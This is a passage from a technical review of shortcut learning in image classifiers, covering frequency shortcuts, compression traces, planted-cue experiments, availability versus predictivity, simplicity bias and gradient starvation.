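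The group tested for harm with drawings, paintings, toys and other renditions of related classes. A network trained on zebras was scored as correct if it called a horse a zebra. The plain ResNet18 did so for only 3% of the horses, compared with an average of 37% across the ten classes. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the stripes had kept the network from learning the animal's shape, but stripes are a sensible way to tell a zebra from a horse. They also give a more convincing example, in which the network was over 99% confident that a person in zebra-patterned clothes was a zebra.

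### A thousand classes

Testing frequencies one at a time is slow, and it misses those that matter only in combination. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) instead used a random search that covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The search divides the frequencies into large patches and generates hundreds of random selections, each with 60% of the patches. It keeps the selections that give the lowest loss for each class, divides those into smaller patches and repeats. After six stages, about 5% of the frequencies ($0.6^6$) remain. A full search took about nine days, compared with an estimated 354 days for the older method.

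The next table shows how many classes each network still recognised at a rate above a given threshold when the images contained only the remaining frequencies. ResNet18 and ResNet50 are convolutional, ViT-b is a transformer, and CCT is a transformer whose first layers are convolutional.

| | Over 10% recognised | Over 50% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
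| ViT-b | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Depending on the threshold, ResNet50 therefore has a frequency shortcut for two fifths of the classes or for almost none. The result also depends on the search method. On the ten-class dataset, the older method found that ResNet18 recognised 8% of airliners from their dominant frequencies. The new search found a different 5% of the frequencies from which ResNet18 recognised 88% of airliners. A low score in the earlier table is therefore poor evidence that no shortcut exists.

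The new method could also exaggerate the effect. It picks the best of 5,500 selections of frequencies per class, and Wang and colleagues count how often the network recognises the class but not how often it mistakes other pictures for it. A selection could therefore score well because the filter itself makes pictures look like the class. The only class that ResNet18 recognised in more than 90% of filtered photographs was "window screen", at 94%, compared with 66% of ordinary photographs. A picture rebuilt from a few frequencies can contain regular stripes or grids, which look rather like a window screen.

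These frequencies give little cause for concern if a network only has to classify photographs. The networks were generally more accurate on the classes with shortcuts than on the others, both on ordinary photographs and on ones with added noise, blur or bad weather. CCT, which had the most shortcuts, was about as accurate as ResNet50 on ordinary photographs but scored 57.7% on the corrupted ones, compared with 48.9% for ResNet50. On cartoons, paintings and other renditions, the networks were less accurate on the classes with shortcuts, apparently because the renditions had lost the textures that most of these frequencies represent.

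### When removing information helps

Most of these studies use everyday objects, but Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, examined tasks where texture is the core feature, including telling apart tissue types under a microscope, fabrics, and kinds of ground such as leaves and grass. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V3, and two small transformers.

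The researchers sorted the frequencies of each image from lowest to highest and removed them from the test images one group at a time. The fall in accuracy measured how much a trained network relied on each group. ResNet-50 depended heavily on the lowest frequencies in the ground and tissue tasks. Removing the lowest component alone lowered its accuracy by 28% in the ground task and 24% in the tissue task. On CIFAR-10, its reliance was spread more evenly across frequencies.

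They then removed low frequencies from the training images as well and trained new networks. This made most of the networks more accurate on ordinary test images, by up to 10%. The figures for the ground task average six training settings with the standard optimiser:

| Lowest components removed | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.0% |
| One | 76.0% |
| Four | 76.8% |

Almost all of the gain came from removing the lowest component of the group's transform, which is the average brightness of each colour channel over the whole image. The network apparently did better without information about how bright or green a patch of ground was overall.

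ResNet-50 did worse with the average colour than without it, which is stronger evidence of a shortcut bias than the pixel experiments provide. Extra information never makes an ideal classifier worse, because it can ignore what doesn't help. ResNet-50 must therefore have given the colour too much weight.

But it may not be a shortcut in the usual sense, because it lowered accuracy even on the i.i.d. test. Overfitting is plausible, with only about 24,000 training images in 40 classes. Şirin and colleagues define shortcuts more broadly, to include those that lead to poor results on i.i.d. tests.

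Light artificial fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, also greatly reduced accuracy in the texture tasks, and removing low frequencies restored up to 40%. Blur did little harm to the original networks, but it was often more damaging once this treatment had switched them to finer detail.

Removing low frequencies raised accuracy on ordinary test images in 10 of 12 combinations of network and task. The two exceptions were the transformers on fabrics, where the photographs show people wearing the clothes against a background. In two further tasks, classifying galaxies and satellite images, removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 1% but improved results on corrupted images by 3% to 7%. The lowest frequencies seem to have been useful in these two tasks but easily disrupted by corruption.

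### Traces of the camera and the file

A photograph also carries faint traces of how it was taken and stored. JPEG compression, for example, divides an image into small blocks and rounds off the frequencies in each, more coarsely at lower quality settings. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied how such traces affect vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use.

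The traces can be useful to a network only because they correlate with image content. For example, photographers use longer lenses for football than for plots of land. The group measured these links with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest possible link). The link between JPEG settings and class was only 0.047 in the usual ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version, including the convolutional ConvNeXt, were more sensitive to the traces, but the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

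Stojnić and colleagues removed this difficulty with a controlled experiment. They recompressed ImageNet using 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one combination to each class. They varied the share of images that had their class's combination from 0% to 100%, and gave the remaining images a random combination. They trained a ResNet50, a convolutional network, at each level.

The JPEG settings interfered more with recognition when the link was stronger. Accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training set. On the original test images, accuracy hardly changed when the link was weak but fell markedly when the link was strong. The networks also became better at detecting how an image had been resized and which make of camera had taken it, although the group had planted neither cue. They seem to have become more sensitive to fine traces in general.

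Even at full strength, the planted JPEG settings only narrowed the choice of class, whereas the pixel in CIFAR-10 identified the class by itself. There were 22 combinations of settings for 1,000 classes, so each combination belonged to about 45 classes, and a network using only the settings would name the right class about 2% of the time. The settings still made the network worse at recognising objects in images without them.

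With natural links, the effect is much smaller. A ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet contained enough information to identify an image's JPEG setting, out of six options, 37% of the time. To see whether this affected recognition, the group classified each test image by finding the most similar training images according to the network. In one condition, training images of the same class shared the test image's JPEG setting, and in the other, images of different classes shared it. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two conditions.

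Training with random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring reduced the difference to 1.4 points, and overall accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.3%. Accuracy on sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. The group suggests that reducing reliance on camera and file traces helps with unfamiliar images, but the same changes also discourage networks from using texture and colour, so the improvement on sketches may have little to do with those traces.

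The group also tested camera traces, using captioned photographs from the web. They selected three sets of 6.4 million images in which the link between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396, and trained a ResNet50 on each to match images with captions. The network trained on the set with the strongest link was consistently the most easily misled by the type of camera and the worst at recognising objects.

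### Imperceptible patterns that generalise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that ordinary photographs are full of predictive patterns that people can't see, even when no experimenter has planted any. Their evidence came from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to make a network give the wrong answer.

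They call a pattern useful if it goes with the right label on average. For two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a pattern whose strength in image $x$ is $f(x)$, this means that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is above zero. The pattern is robust if it remains useful after an opponent has made the worst small change $\delta$ to each image, so that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

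A useful pattern that fails this second test is non-robust. An opponent can reverse it with a change too small to notice.

To show that networks learn such patterns, the group altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly until a trained network gave it a chosen wrong label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be classified as a cat. They then relabelled every picture with its chosen label, so nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person, and trained a new convolutional network on these images alone.

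The new network still correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images when the group had chosen the wrong labels at random. In a harder version, the group labelled every image with the class after its own on the list. A network that learned to recognise dogs from these images would call every real dog a frog, the next class on the list, and if it made the same mistake for every class, it would score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, while guessing would give 10%. The small changes must have contained patterns that also predict the class in untouched photographs.

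Gabriel Goh pointed out in a published reply that with random labels, the changes could also have slightly strengthened features that people do see, so the lower figure is the safer evidence. Another reply, by Preetum Nakkiran, described adversarial changes that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Adversarial examples can therefore exploit either real patterns in the data or quirks of a particular network.

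Researchers disagree about whether the real patterns count as shortcuts. Ilyas and colleagues treat them as legitimate features, because training a network only for accuracy does not favour patterns that people can see. Under the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, the answer depends on the tests that the network has to pass. The patterns work on an i.i.d. test but fail when someone tampers with the image. They are therefore shortcuts if the system must resist tampering or is supposed to recognise animals as people do, but not if it only has to sort untouched photographs from a single source.

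Frequency shortcuts seem to be mostly different from the cues that adversarial attacks exploit. When Wang and colleagues applied an adversarial attack to ImageNet photographs, networks were more robust on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes. They suggest this is because such attacks hardly change textures.

### No preferred band

Wang and colleagues found that an image classifier can learn a class first even when its images contain only the highest frequencies. Networks are commonly expected to favour low frequencies, because networks that fit smooth curves to data learn the broad trend before the fine detail. The experiment trained ResNet18 on four sets of artificial images made by adding waves together. In each set, one of four classes contained waves from a single frequency band, which ranged from the lowest quarter of the spectrum in one set to the highest in another.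 ResNet18 learned that class first in every set.

The network could have recognised the class with only high frequencies by its lack of low frequencies, because no other class in the design lacked them. Among the ten ImageNet classes, ResNet18 quickly learned zebras, which have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds, whose images are weak at nearly all frequencies. In the ground and tissue tasks, by contrast, ResNet-50 depended on the lowest frequencies, although finer detail gave better results. Whether a network favoured a frequency band seems to have depended on how clearly that band separated the classes in a particular dataset.

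How visible a cue is to people doesn't predict whether a network will use it. Networks have used a single pixel and a JPEG setting, which are very hard to see, and the average colour of a patch of ground, which is obvious. A person inspecting the images would have missed the first two cues and dismissed the third as harmless.

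## Experiments that set planted cues against each other

To study why a network picks one cue over another, researchers can build data in which two or more cues predict the label, set how reliable each one is, and see which the network uses. This is more direct than collecting more examples of shortcuts, which is unlikely to reveal the reason. When the cues are equally reliable, reliability can't explain a consistent preference for one of them.

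### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of every combination. From these 100,000 images they picked training sets in which two of the properties always went together. If every triangle is red and every trapezoid is orange, a network can learn the classes from either shape or colour.

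They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on such sets and then tested which property each network represented. They froze the network and trained a single linear layer to identify the shape, colour or texture from the responses in its upper layers, using images in which the three properties varied independently. One property was always much easier to identify than the other, with colour easier than shape and shape easier than texture. The other property was sometimes harder to identify than before training, although it had predicted the label perfectly during training.

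Networks with random weights showed the same order. The linear layer classified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and it classified shape more accurately than texture. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest examining an untrained network as a way to predict, with little computation, which features it might use once trained.

The evidence for this from images is thin because the experiments tested only two pairs of properties, colour against shape and shape against texture. The results would match the order by chance a quarter of the time. A property that is easy to read also doesn't necessarily decide the answer. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, shape was easier to read than texture from the convolutional layers, but the network's answers followed texture more often.

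They also tested what happens when one property predicts the label perfectly and another only partly. After training, the network usually represented the partial cue no better than before, and often worse. Making the partial cue more predictive changed this decline little at most levels of correlation. The cue became slightly easier to read from the network only when the two properties matched in 90% of images.

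### An easy cue against a more reliable one

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a network can favor an easier feature over a more reliable one, using strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. Half of each string contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. In the other half, the hard feature was whether two particular digits differed. No linear layer can compute this, because neither digit alone is correlated with the answer.

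The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature did, from 50% to 100%. They trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples and tested its reliance on each feature by making the other uninformative. The network used the hard feature when the easy one was unreliable, but it already preferred the easy one when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

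A shortage of data does not explain this, because anyone who knew to compare pairs of digits would easily have found the better feature in the 256 examples. The hard half of the string has 16 digits, which form 120 pairs. The right pair would match the label in about 230 of the examples, while an unrelated pair would match in about 128, give or take 8.

When the easy feature was only 65% reliable, the network learned it first, then relied on it less as it learned the hard one. The network trained on Waterbirds had followed a similar course, learning the background before the birds. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used a similar set of shapes, textures and colours, and identifies learning order as one influence on what a network represents.

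### Colour, size, shape and orientation

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested networks' decisions rather than their representations. They used small pictures of simple shapes, with three possible values each for colour, size, shape and orientation. In the training set all four cues varied together, so one class might be small white squares at one angle. A network could classify these images perfectly using any one of the four cues.

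The test set contained every combination. For each cue $k$, the group computed how often the network's answer matched the value of that cue. With $K$ cues and $L$ values of each, there are $L^K$ combinations $v=(v_1,\dots,v_K)$, and the score is

$$\text{acc}_k = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{v} P\big(f(x_v)=v_k\big),$$

where $x_v$ is an image with the combination $v$ and $f$ is the network's answer. With three values per cue, a network that went only by colour would score 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the others.

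The group trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points. All three scored nearly 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer used no other cue, while ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the group removed colour from the cues, size became the dominant cue.

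They repeated the test on photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the cues. All three networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, but less strongly than they had favoured colour. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on images where the cues agreed, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled feature. Hair or lighting could have varied with the labelled properties, which makes this ranking harder to interpret than the ranking for drawn shapes.

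### How many solutions use each cue

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by the number of ways a network can implement each rule. Training adjusts the network's weights until the loss is close to zero, and many different settings of the weights classify the training images perfectly. If far more of these settings produce a network that classifies by colour than by orientation, training is more likely to end at one that classifies by colour.

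Counting these points directly is impossible, so the researchers compared the areas around them. They first trained ResNet20 to use one cue, on images where only that cue matched the label. They then shifted its weights in a random direction and trained it again on images where all the cues agreed. The further they could shift the weights before the network stopped returning to the same cue, the larger that cue's basin of attraction. Networks that started near a colour solution returned to colour even after large shifts, while those that started near other solutions gradually switched to colour as the shifts grew.

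They also connected pairs of solutions with curved paths along which the loss stayed near zero. On the path from a colour solution to an orientation solution, the network used colour until it was close to the orientation end. This fits the idea that colour solutions are more common, though a path covers very little of a high-dimensional space.

The group's reason for the difference in number is simplicity bias. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Earlier theoretical work argued that the probability of getting a function $f$ from randomly chosen weights obeys roughly

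$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is an approximation to the function's complexity and $a>0$ and $b$ are constants. Complex functions must therefore be rare. The formula only sets an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that every simple function is common.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers used a substitute. They shrank ResNet20 until it could barely learn a cue, then counted its remaining parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The table compares the results.

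| Cue | Place in ResNet20's preferences | Place by size of basin | Parameters needed to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

Ranking the cues by parameter count gives exactly the networks' order of preference, but ranking them by basin width puts shape ahead of size, where the networks prefer size. Scimeca and colleagues say that the basins "largely" follow the preferences. If the number of solutions caused the preference, the basins should match it best, so this explanation has less support than the parameter counts suggest. The mismatch could arise because a basin's width in a few random directions may be a poor estimate of its volume.

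The parameter counts also come from training small versions of ResNet20. They measure how easily this kind of network learns a cue and would be different for a network that handled rotation well, so they are weaker evidence about complexity in general. They are still useful for predicting preferences because the researchers measured each cue separately, without making it compete with the others.

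### A model with two adjustable features

The researchers could not adjust how easy each cue in these images was to learn, only measure it afterwards. Hermann and colleagues, who introduced availability as a concept separate from predictivity, built a model in which they could set the two independently.

Every example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. Each number averages $\mu_i$ in positive examples and $-\mu_i$ in negative ones, and varies around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best guess from one feature alone is its sign. Its predictivity is the probability that this guess is right,

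$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\operatorname{erf}\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where erf is a standard function for areas under a bell curve. An average of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and an average of 1.04 gives 85%.

The network receives these two numbers combined into a list of 100 numbers, which is the sum of a contribution $\alpha_i w_i z_i$ from each feature. Here $w_i$ is a random vector of length 1, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's amplification. If $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ is 64, the shortcut varies 64 times as widely in the input as it would if the two were equally amplified.

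Amplifying a feature leaves its predictivity unchanged, because the noise grows as much as the signal. But in gradient descent, the update to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so a larger input changes the weight more. A given change in the weight also has a larger effect on the output. A network can therefore learn to use an amplified feature sooner.

The other way to change availability is nesting, which passes a feature's contribution through $\eta_i$ random layers before adding it to the input. Each layer mixes the numbers and applies an S-shaped function called tanh. The feature's information is still in the input, but the network has to undo the layers to recover it.

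### Measuring shortcut bias

After training, Hermann and colleagues tested each network on a grid of 900 points, made by combining 30 values of the shortcut with 30 values of the core feature. They computed

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_{i}\hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_{i}\hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of points and $\hat y_i$ is the network's decision. The scale runs from $-1$ to $+1$ if a positive decision counts as 1 and a negative one as 0. A network that followed only the shortcut would then classify 450 points as positive, all with a positive $z_s$. The first sum would be 450 and the second zero, so its reliance would be $2/900 \times 450 = 1$. A network that used only the core feature would score $-1$, and one that used both equally would score 0.

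To get the shortcut bias, they subtract the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

They gave the noise in the two features a correlation of 0.6. If the core feature is 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight, which is a reliance of about $-0.67$ on this scale. A network that used both features equally would therefore have a bias of about $+0.67$. A positive bias means the network uses the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but it may still use the core feature more than the shortcut.

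The measure also ignores whether a network uses the shortcut positively or negatively. When the shortcut's predictivity is below about 78%, the optimal classifier gives it a negative weight, using it to estimate and subtract the noise that the two features share. Because the formula takes absolute values, it treats this the same as following the shortcut, so the scores are hardest to interpret when the shortcut is weak.

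### Amplification, depth and nonlinearity

Hermann and colleagues' standard network was fully connected, with a depth of eight, 128 units per layer and ReLU activations, which replace negative sums with zero. They trained it on 3,200 examples and averaged the results of ten runs. When both features were 90% predictive, the network relied more on the amplified one. They report that with enough amplification, it could rely more on the shortcut even when the core feature was more predictive.

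One of their example networks had a bias of 0.53 towards the shortcut. If the shortcut was 85% predictive, as in their next experiment, the network's reliance was about $-0.14$, which means that it still used the core feature slightly more than the shortcut despite its large bias.

They then kept the data the same and changed the network. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks had a larger bias. In a separate test with equally predictive features and an amplification ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh had a larger bias than linear networks, which only add up weighted inputs. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks were relatively unbiased. A linear network can fully compensate for amplification by giving the larger input a smaller weight, but this does not explain why a nonlinear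 network fails to do the same.

Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. The group amplified both features equally but put the core feature behind additional random layers, leaving the shortcut near the surface. Networks preferred the shallower feature, much as they had preferred the easy feature in the strings of ones and zeros. These results are averages of only three runs.

### Circles and squares

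These were fully connected networks trained on lists of numbers. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, had already found that convolutional networks preferred cues with a stronger signal and less noise, whether the cue was a texture, a shape or a colour. When two objects in an image were cues for different labels, the networks preferred the object that covered more pixels.

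Hermann and colleagues put their two features into images of this kind, using a circle's colour for the value of the shortcut and a square's colour for the value of the core feature. They placed the two shapes at random without overlap. They varied area instead of amplification, starting from 400 pixels and making the circle up to five times larger than the square.

When the two colours were equally predictive, ResNet-18's bias grew as the circle became larger relative to the square. When the circle was four times as large, the network had a shortcut bias even when the circle's colour was less predictive. Both cues were colours, so a general preference for colour over shape can't explain the result.

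A circle of 1,600 pixels covers about 3% of these 224 by 224 images. A background usually covers much more, which the researchers suggest may be why networks fail to use the smaller object in front of it. But size can't be the only thing that makes a cue available, because networks also relied on a single planted pixel, though its high predictivity may have made up for its small size.

### What the kernel theorem predicts

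Hermann and colleagues also analysed their two-feature model mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel of a very wide network with one hidden layer. For ReLU units, they use a kernel that measures the similarity of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ by their lengths and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$k(x,x') = \|x\|\,\|x'\|\,h(\cos\theta),\qquad h(u)=\frac{1}{\pi}\left(u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\right).$$

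The network's prediction is a combination of the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are the functions that the kernel only rescales. In this problem, one eigenfunction matters for a linear network and two matter for the approximate ReLU network.

The researchers then calculate how the prediction changes when they stretch one feature slightly. They measure the alignment between the old and new predictions, which is 1 if the two differ only in size. A feature's sensitivity, $\zeta_i$, is a derivative of this alignment with respect to the amount of stretching. They use the lowest-order derivative that differs between the two features, and treat the feature with the larger $|\zeta_i|$ as the one the network relies on more.

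For a linear network, the alignment stays at 1 whichever feature they stretch, so the two sensitivities are always equal. For the ReLU network, they are equal up to the eighth derivative. At the ninth,

$$|\zeta_s|-|\zeta_c| = \frac{5670\,(a_s a_c\mu_s\mu_c)^8}{(a_s^2\mu_s^2+a_c^2\mu_c^2)^9}\left(a_s^2\mu_s^2-a_c^2\mu_c^2\right),$$

where $a_s$ and $a_c$ are the amplifications. The fraction is always positive, so only the last bracket determines which feature wins. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a_i\mu_i$.

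Suppose the core feature is 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, so that their averages are about 1.28 and 1.04. The shortcut wins if

$$\frac{a_s}{a_c} > \frac{\mu_c}{\mu_s} \approx \frac{1.28}{1.04} \approx 1.24.$$

If the shortcut's amplification is 1.1 times that of the core feature, the products are 1.14 and 1.28, and the core feature wins. If it is twice as large, the shortcut wins by 2.07 to 1.28. The same calculation gives the threshold for other shortcuts:

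| Predictivity of the shortcut (core feature 90%) | $\mu_s$ | Amplification ratio above which the shortcut wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 5.06 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 2.44 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| 85% | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.00 |

The theorem makes the trade-off between a feature's availability and its predictiveness unusually explicit. Like the experiments, it shows that an available feature can beat a more predictive one. But the experiments on depth and activation used ratios of 64 and 32, which are so far above the thresholds that they test only the direction of the effect, not where the thresholds lie.

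The result also depends on several approximations. Hermann and colleagues replace $h(u)$ with $\frac{815}{3072}(1+u)^2$, which gives 1.06 instead of 1 for identical directions and 0.27 instead of 0.32 for perpendicular ones. The network is fully connected, not convolutional, and has only one hidden layer.

They also assume that examples vary very little around their class average. This is hard to reconcile with a predictivity of 85% or 90%, since a feature is wrong only when an example varies enough from the average to give the feature the wrong sign. The calculation in effect treats each class as a single point and uses $\mu_i$ to represent predictivity.

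A linear network uses both features but has zero sensitivity to stretching either one, so this sensitivity doesn't measure reliance. In the ReLU network, the effect is extremely small. If the two products start out equal and one feature is then stretched to twice its size, the group's formulas give an alignment of about 0.9999998 instead of 1. These formulas therefore can't explain why the trained networks' biases were so large. The theorem predicts which feature has the advantage, but not a trained network's shortcut bias or error rate. Other mathematical accounts analyse training in simpler networks.

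### Birds and smiles

Hermann and colleagues next tested natural images. They trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, in which the bird was 99% predictive and the background's predictivity varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on those where they conflicted. The optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less. They found the same pattern in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, when the network predicted the label "attractive" and smiling was the other cue.

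The researchers infer that the background is more available than the bird, and smiling more available than attractiveness, "in the absence of predictivity as an explanatory factor". Availability is therefore their name for whatever predictivity leaves unexplained, so saying that the network relied so much on the background because it was more available only repeats the observation. The explanation isn't circular in the synthetic experiments, because the researchers set the amplification, nesting or size before they trained the network.

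The excess may also come from the difficulty of identifying the bird. A classifier given the correct identity of both the bird and the background should follow the bird whenever they conflict, since no background here is more than 99% predictive. But a network has to identify the bird from pixels after training on about 1,200 photographs, which might leave some birds uncertain. Even an ideal statistician with the same photographs could then give the background some weight. The problem is worse for CelebA, because attractiveness is a matter of opinion and the pixels may not determine the label.

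### Changing the background directly

Hermann and colleagues got better evidence by altering the images. They made the birds larger, or removed parts of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise to it, and trained networks at least 500 times for each type of change. Larger birds and less informative backgrounds made the networks more accurate on images where the two cues conflicted. The background's nominal predictivity did not explain all of the variation. Pretraining helped, but a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer retrained, was also sensitive to these changes.

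Networks trained with birds at the 40% size setting relied mainly on the background, while those trained at the 80% setting relied mainly on the bird. Heatmaps were consistent with this, which is reasonable support here because the researchers already knew which cues to look for.

These tests avoid the circularity because the researchers chose the size or colour without looking at how much the network relied on each cue. They do not isolate availability perfectly. Enlarging a bird leaves less background but also shows the bird in more detail. Strong noise or blur can make it impossible to tell land from water, so the visible background predicts the bird's label less well, even though the background is still labelled as land or water as before. Changes of size and colour are easier to interpret because a person can usually still recognise the scene.

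### Defining availability in advance

A useful measure of availability in unaltered natural images would have to predict a network's reliance on a feature before anyone had observed it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several candidates that researchers have proposed: low spatial frequency, ease of reading a feature from an untrained network, and dependence on a small part of the input's information. It describes availability as "much harder to uniquely define mathematically" than predictivity. Its own experiments measure availability by the number of digits a network must combine to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

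These measures can disagree. Low frequency is a poor general predictor of what a network learns first, since ResNet18 learned one class first even when its images contained only the highest frequencies. How easily a cue can be read from an untrained network and the parameter counts of Scimeca and colleagues both rank colour ahead of shape. But this is a single comparison between simple drawings, and neither group used its measure to predict which cue a network would rely on in natural photographs.

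A low score on the kernel-based measure in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, which rises with predictivity, also doesn't rule out a shortcut. The researchers tested data with two shortcuts, one that the network learned faster than the core feature and one that it learned more slowly in early training. The measure could not detect the slower one.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, although existing accounts all treat it as easy to learn. The paper proposes comparing features by measuring a model's performance on images where they conflict. This is a reasonable way to identify a shortcut, but it can't explain the trained model's behaviour because it depends on that behaviour.

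The direct manipulations avoid this problem but have no common scale. Hermann and colleagues could make a circle four times larger or amplify a list of numbers 64 times, but their experiments give no way to compare those two changes with each other, or either one with the availability of grass behind a cow.

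## What can be proved about simpler networks

Experiments with planted cues show which feature a network ends up using, but not how training produces that result. To study the process mathematically, researchers use much simpler networks, usually with one or two layers and a few input numbers instead of an image. Their proofs show several ways in which ordinary training can favour a shortcut, but the researchers disagree about the cause.

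### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use simple functions of the input even when more complex ones predict as well or better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes. If one input number is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, a single cut at zero separates them. If another number is 0 for one class and either $-1$ or $+1$ for the other, separating them takes two cuts, although this number also identifies the class perfectly.

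Networks trained on data of this kind relied on the one-cut feature alone. Scrambling that feature in the test data reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while scrambling the more complex feature made almost no difference. Convolutional networks behaved the same way on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, using the digit and ignoring the vehicle.

The group also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and many extra inputs of pure noise. After brief training, the weights on the one-cut feature were large, and those on the more complex feature were about as small as those on the noise.

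This happens because of the first few training steps. While the network's output is still near zero, every example affects the weights with equal strength, and the update to a weight is roughly proportional to the average of the label times the input. For the one-cut feature, that average is 1. For the other feature, examples labelled $+1$ contribute 0, and those labelled $-1$ cancel out because half have the value $-1$ and half $+1$. Early training therefore gets almost no signal from this feature.

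Both features were perfect predictors on the training data, so no training example could have revealed the simple feature as unreliable. The result also doesn't show how much predictivity a network would give up for simplicity.

### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, studied what happens to the other features once a network has learned one. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and an output $f$, the margin is $m = yf$, which is positive when the answer is correct and grows with confidence. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient has the size

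$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, and at a margin of 4 it is $1/(1+54.6)$, or about 0.018, which is 28 times smaller. It multiplies the update to every weight in the network, including those that would detect the core feature.

Suppose that a shortcut has the value $\pm 3$ and a core feature $\pm 1$, that the sign of each always matches the label, and that a linear classifier starts with both weights at zero. The shortcut's weight grows three times as fast, and each unit of that weight has three times the effect on the output, so the shortcut always contributes nine times as much as the core feature. If the classifier is trained with both features for as long as it would need to reach a margin of 4 with the core feature alone, it reaches a margin of 6.3, of which the core feature supplies only 0.6. The classifier therefore learns much less of the core feature than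 it would without the shortcut, even though the core feature is equally informative in both cases.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved more generally that, in networks that behave as the neural tangent kernel describes, strengthening one feature can reduce how much the network learns of another that has not changed. Their proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes the square of the network's output to keep predictions from becoming very confident.

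Starvation is weaker when the shortcut has exceptions. Suppose the shortcut gives the right answer for 95% of examples with a margin of 4 and the wrong answer for the other 5% with a margin of $-4$. The common examples contribute $0.95 \times 0.018 = 0.017$ to the total push and the exceptions contribute $0.05 \times 0.982 = 0.049$, so about three quarters of the push comes from the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Starvation should therefore be most severe when the shortcut almost never fails.

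### Margins and memorised exceptions

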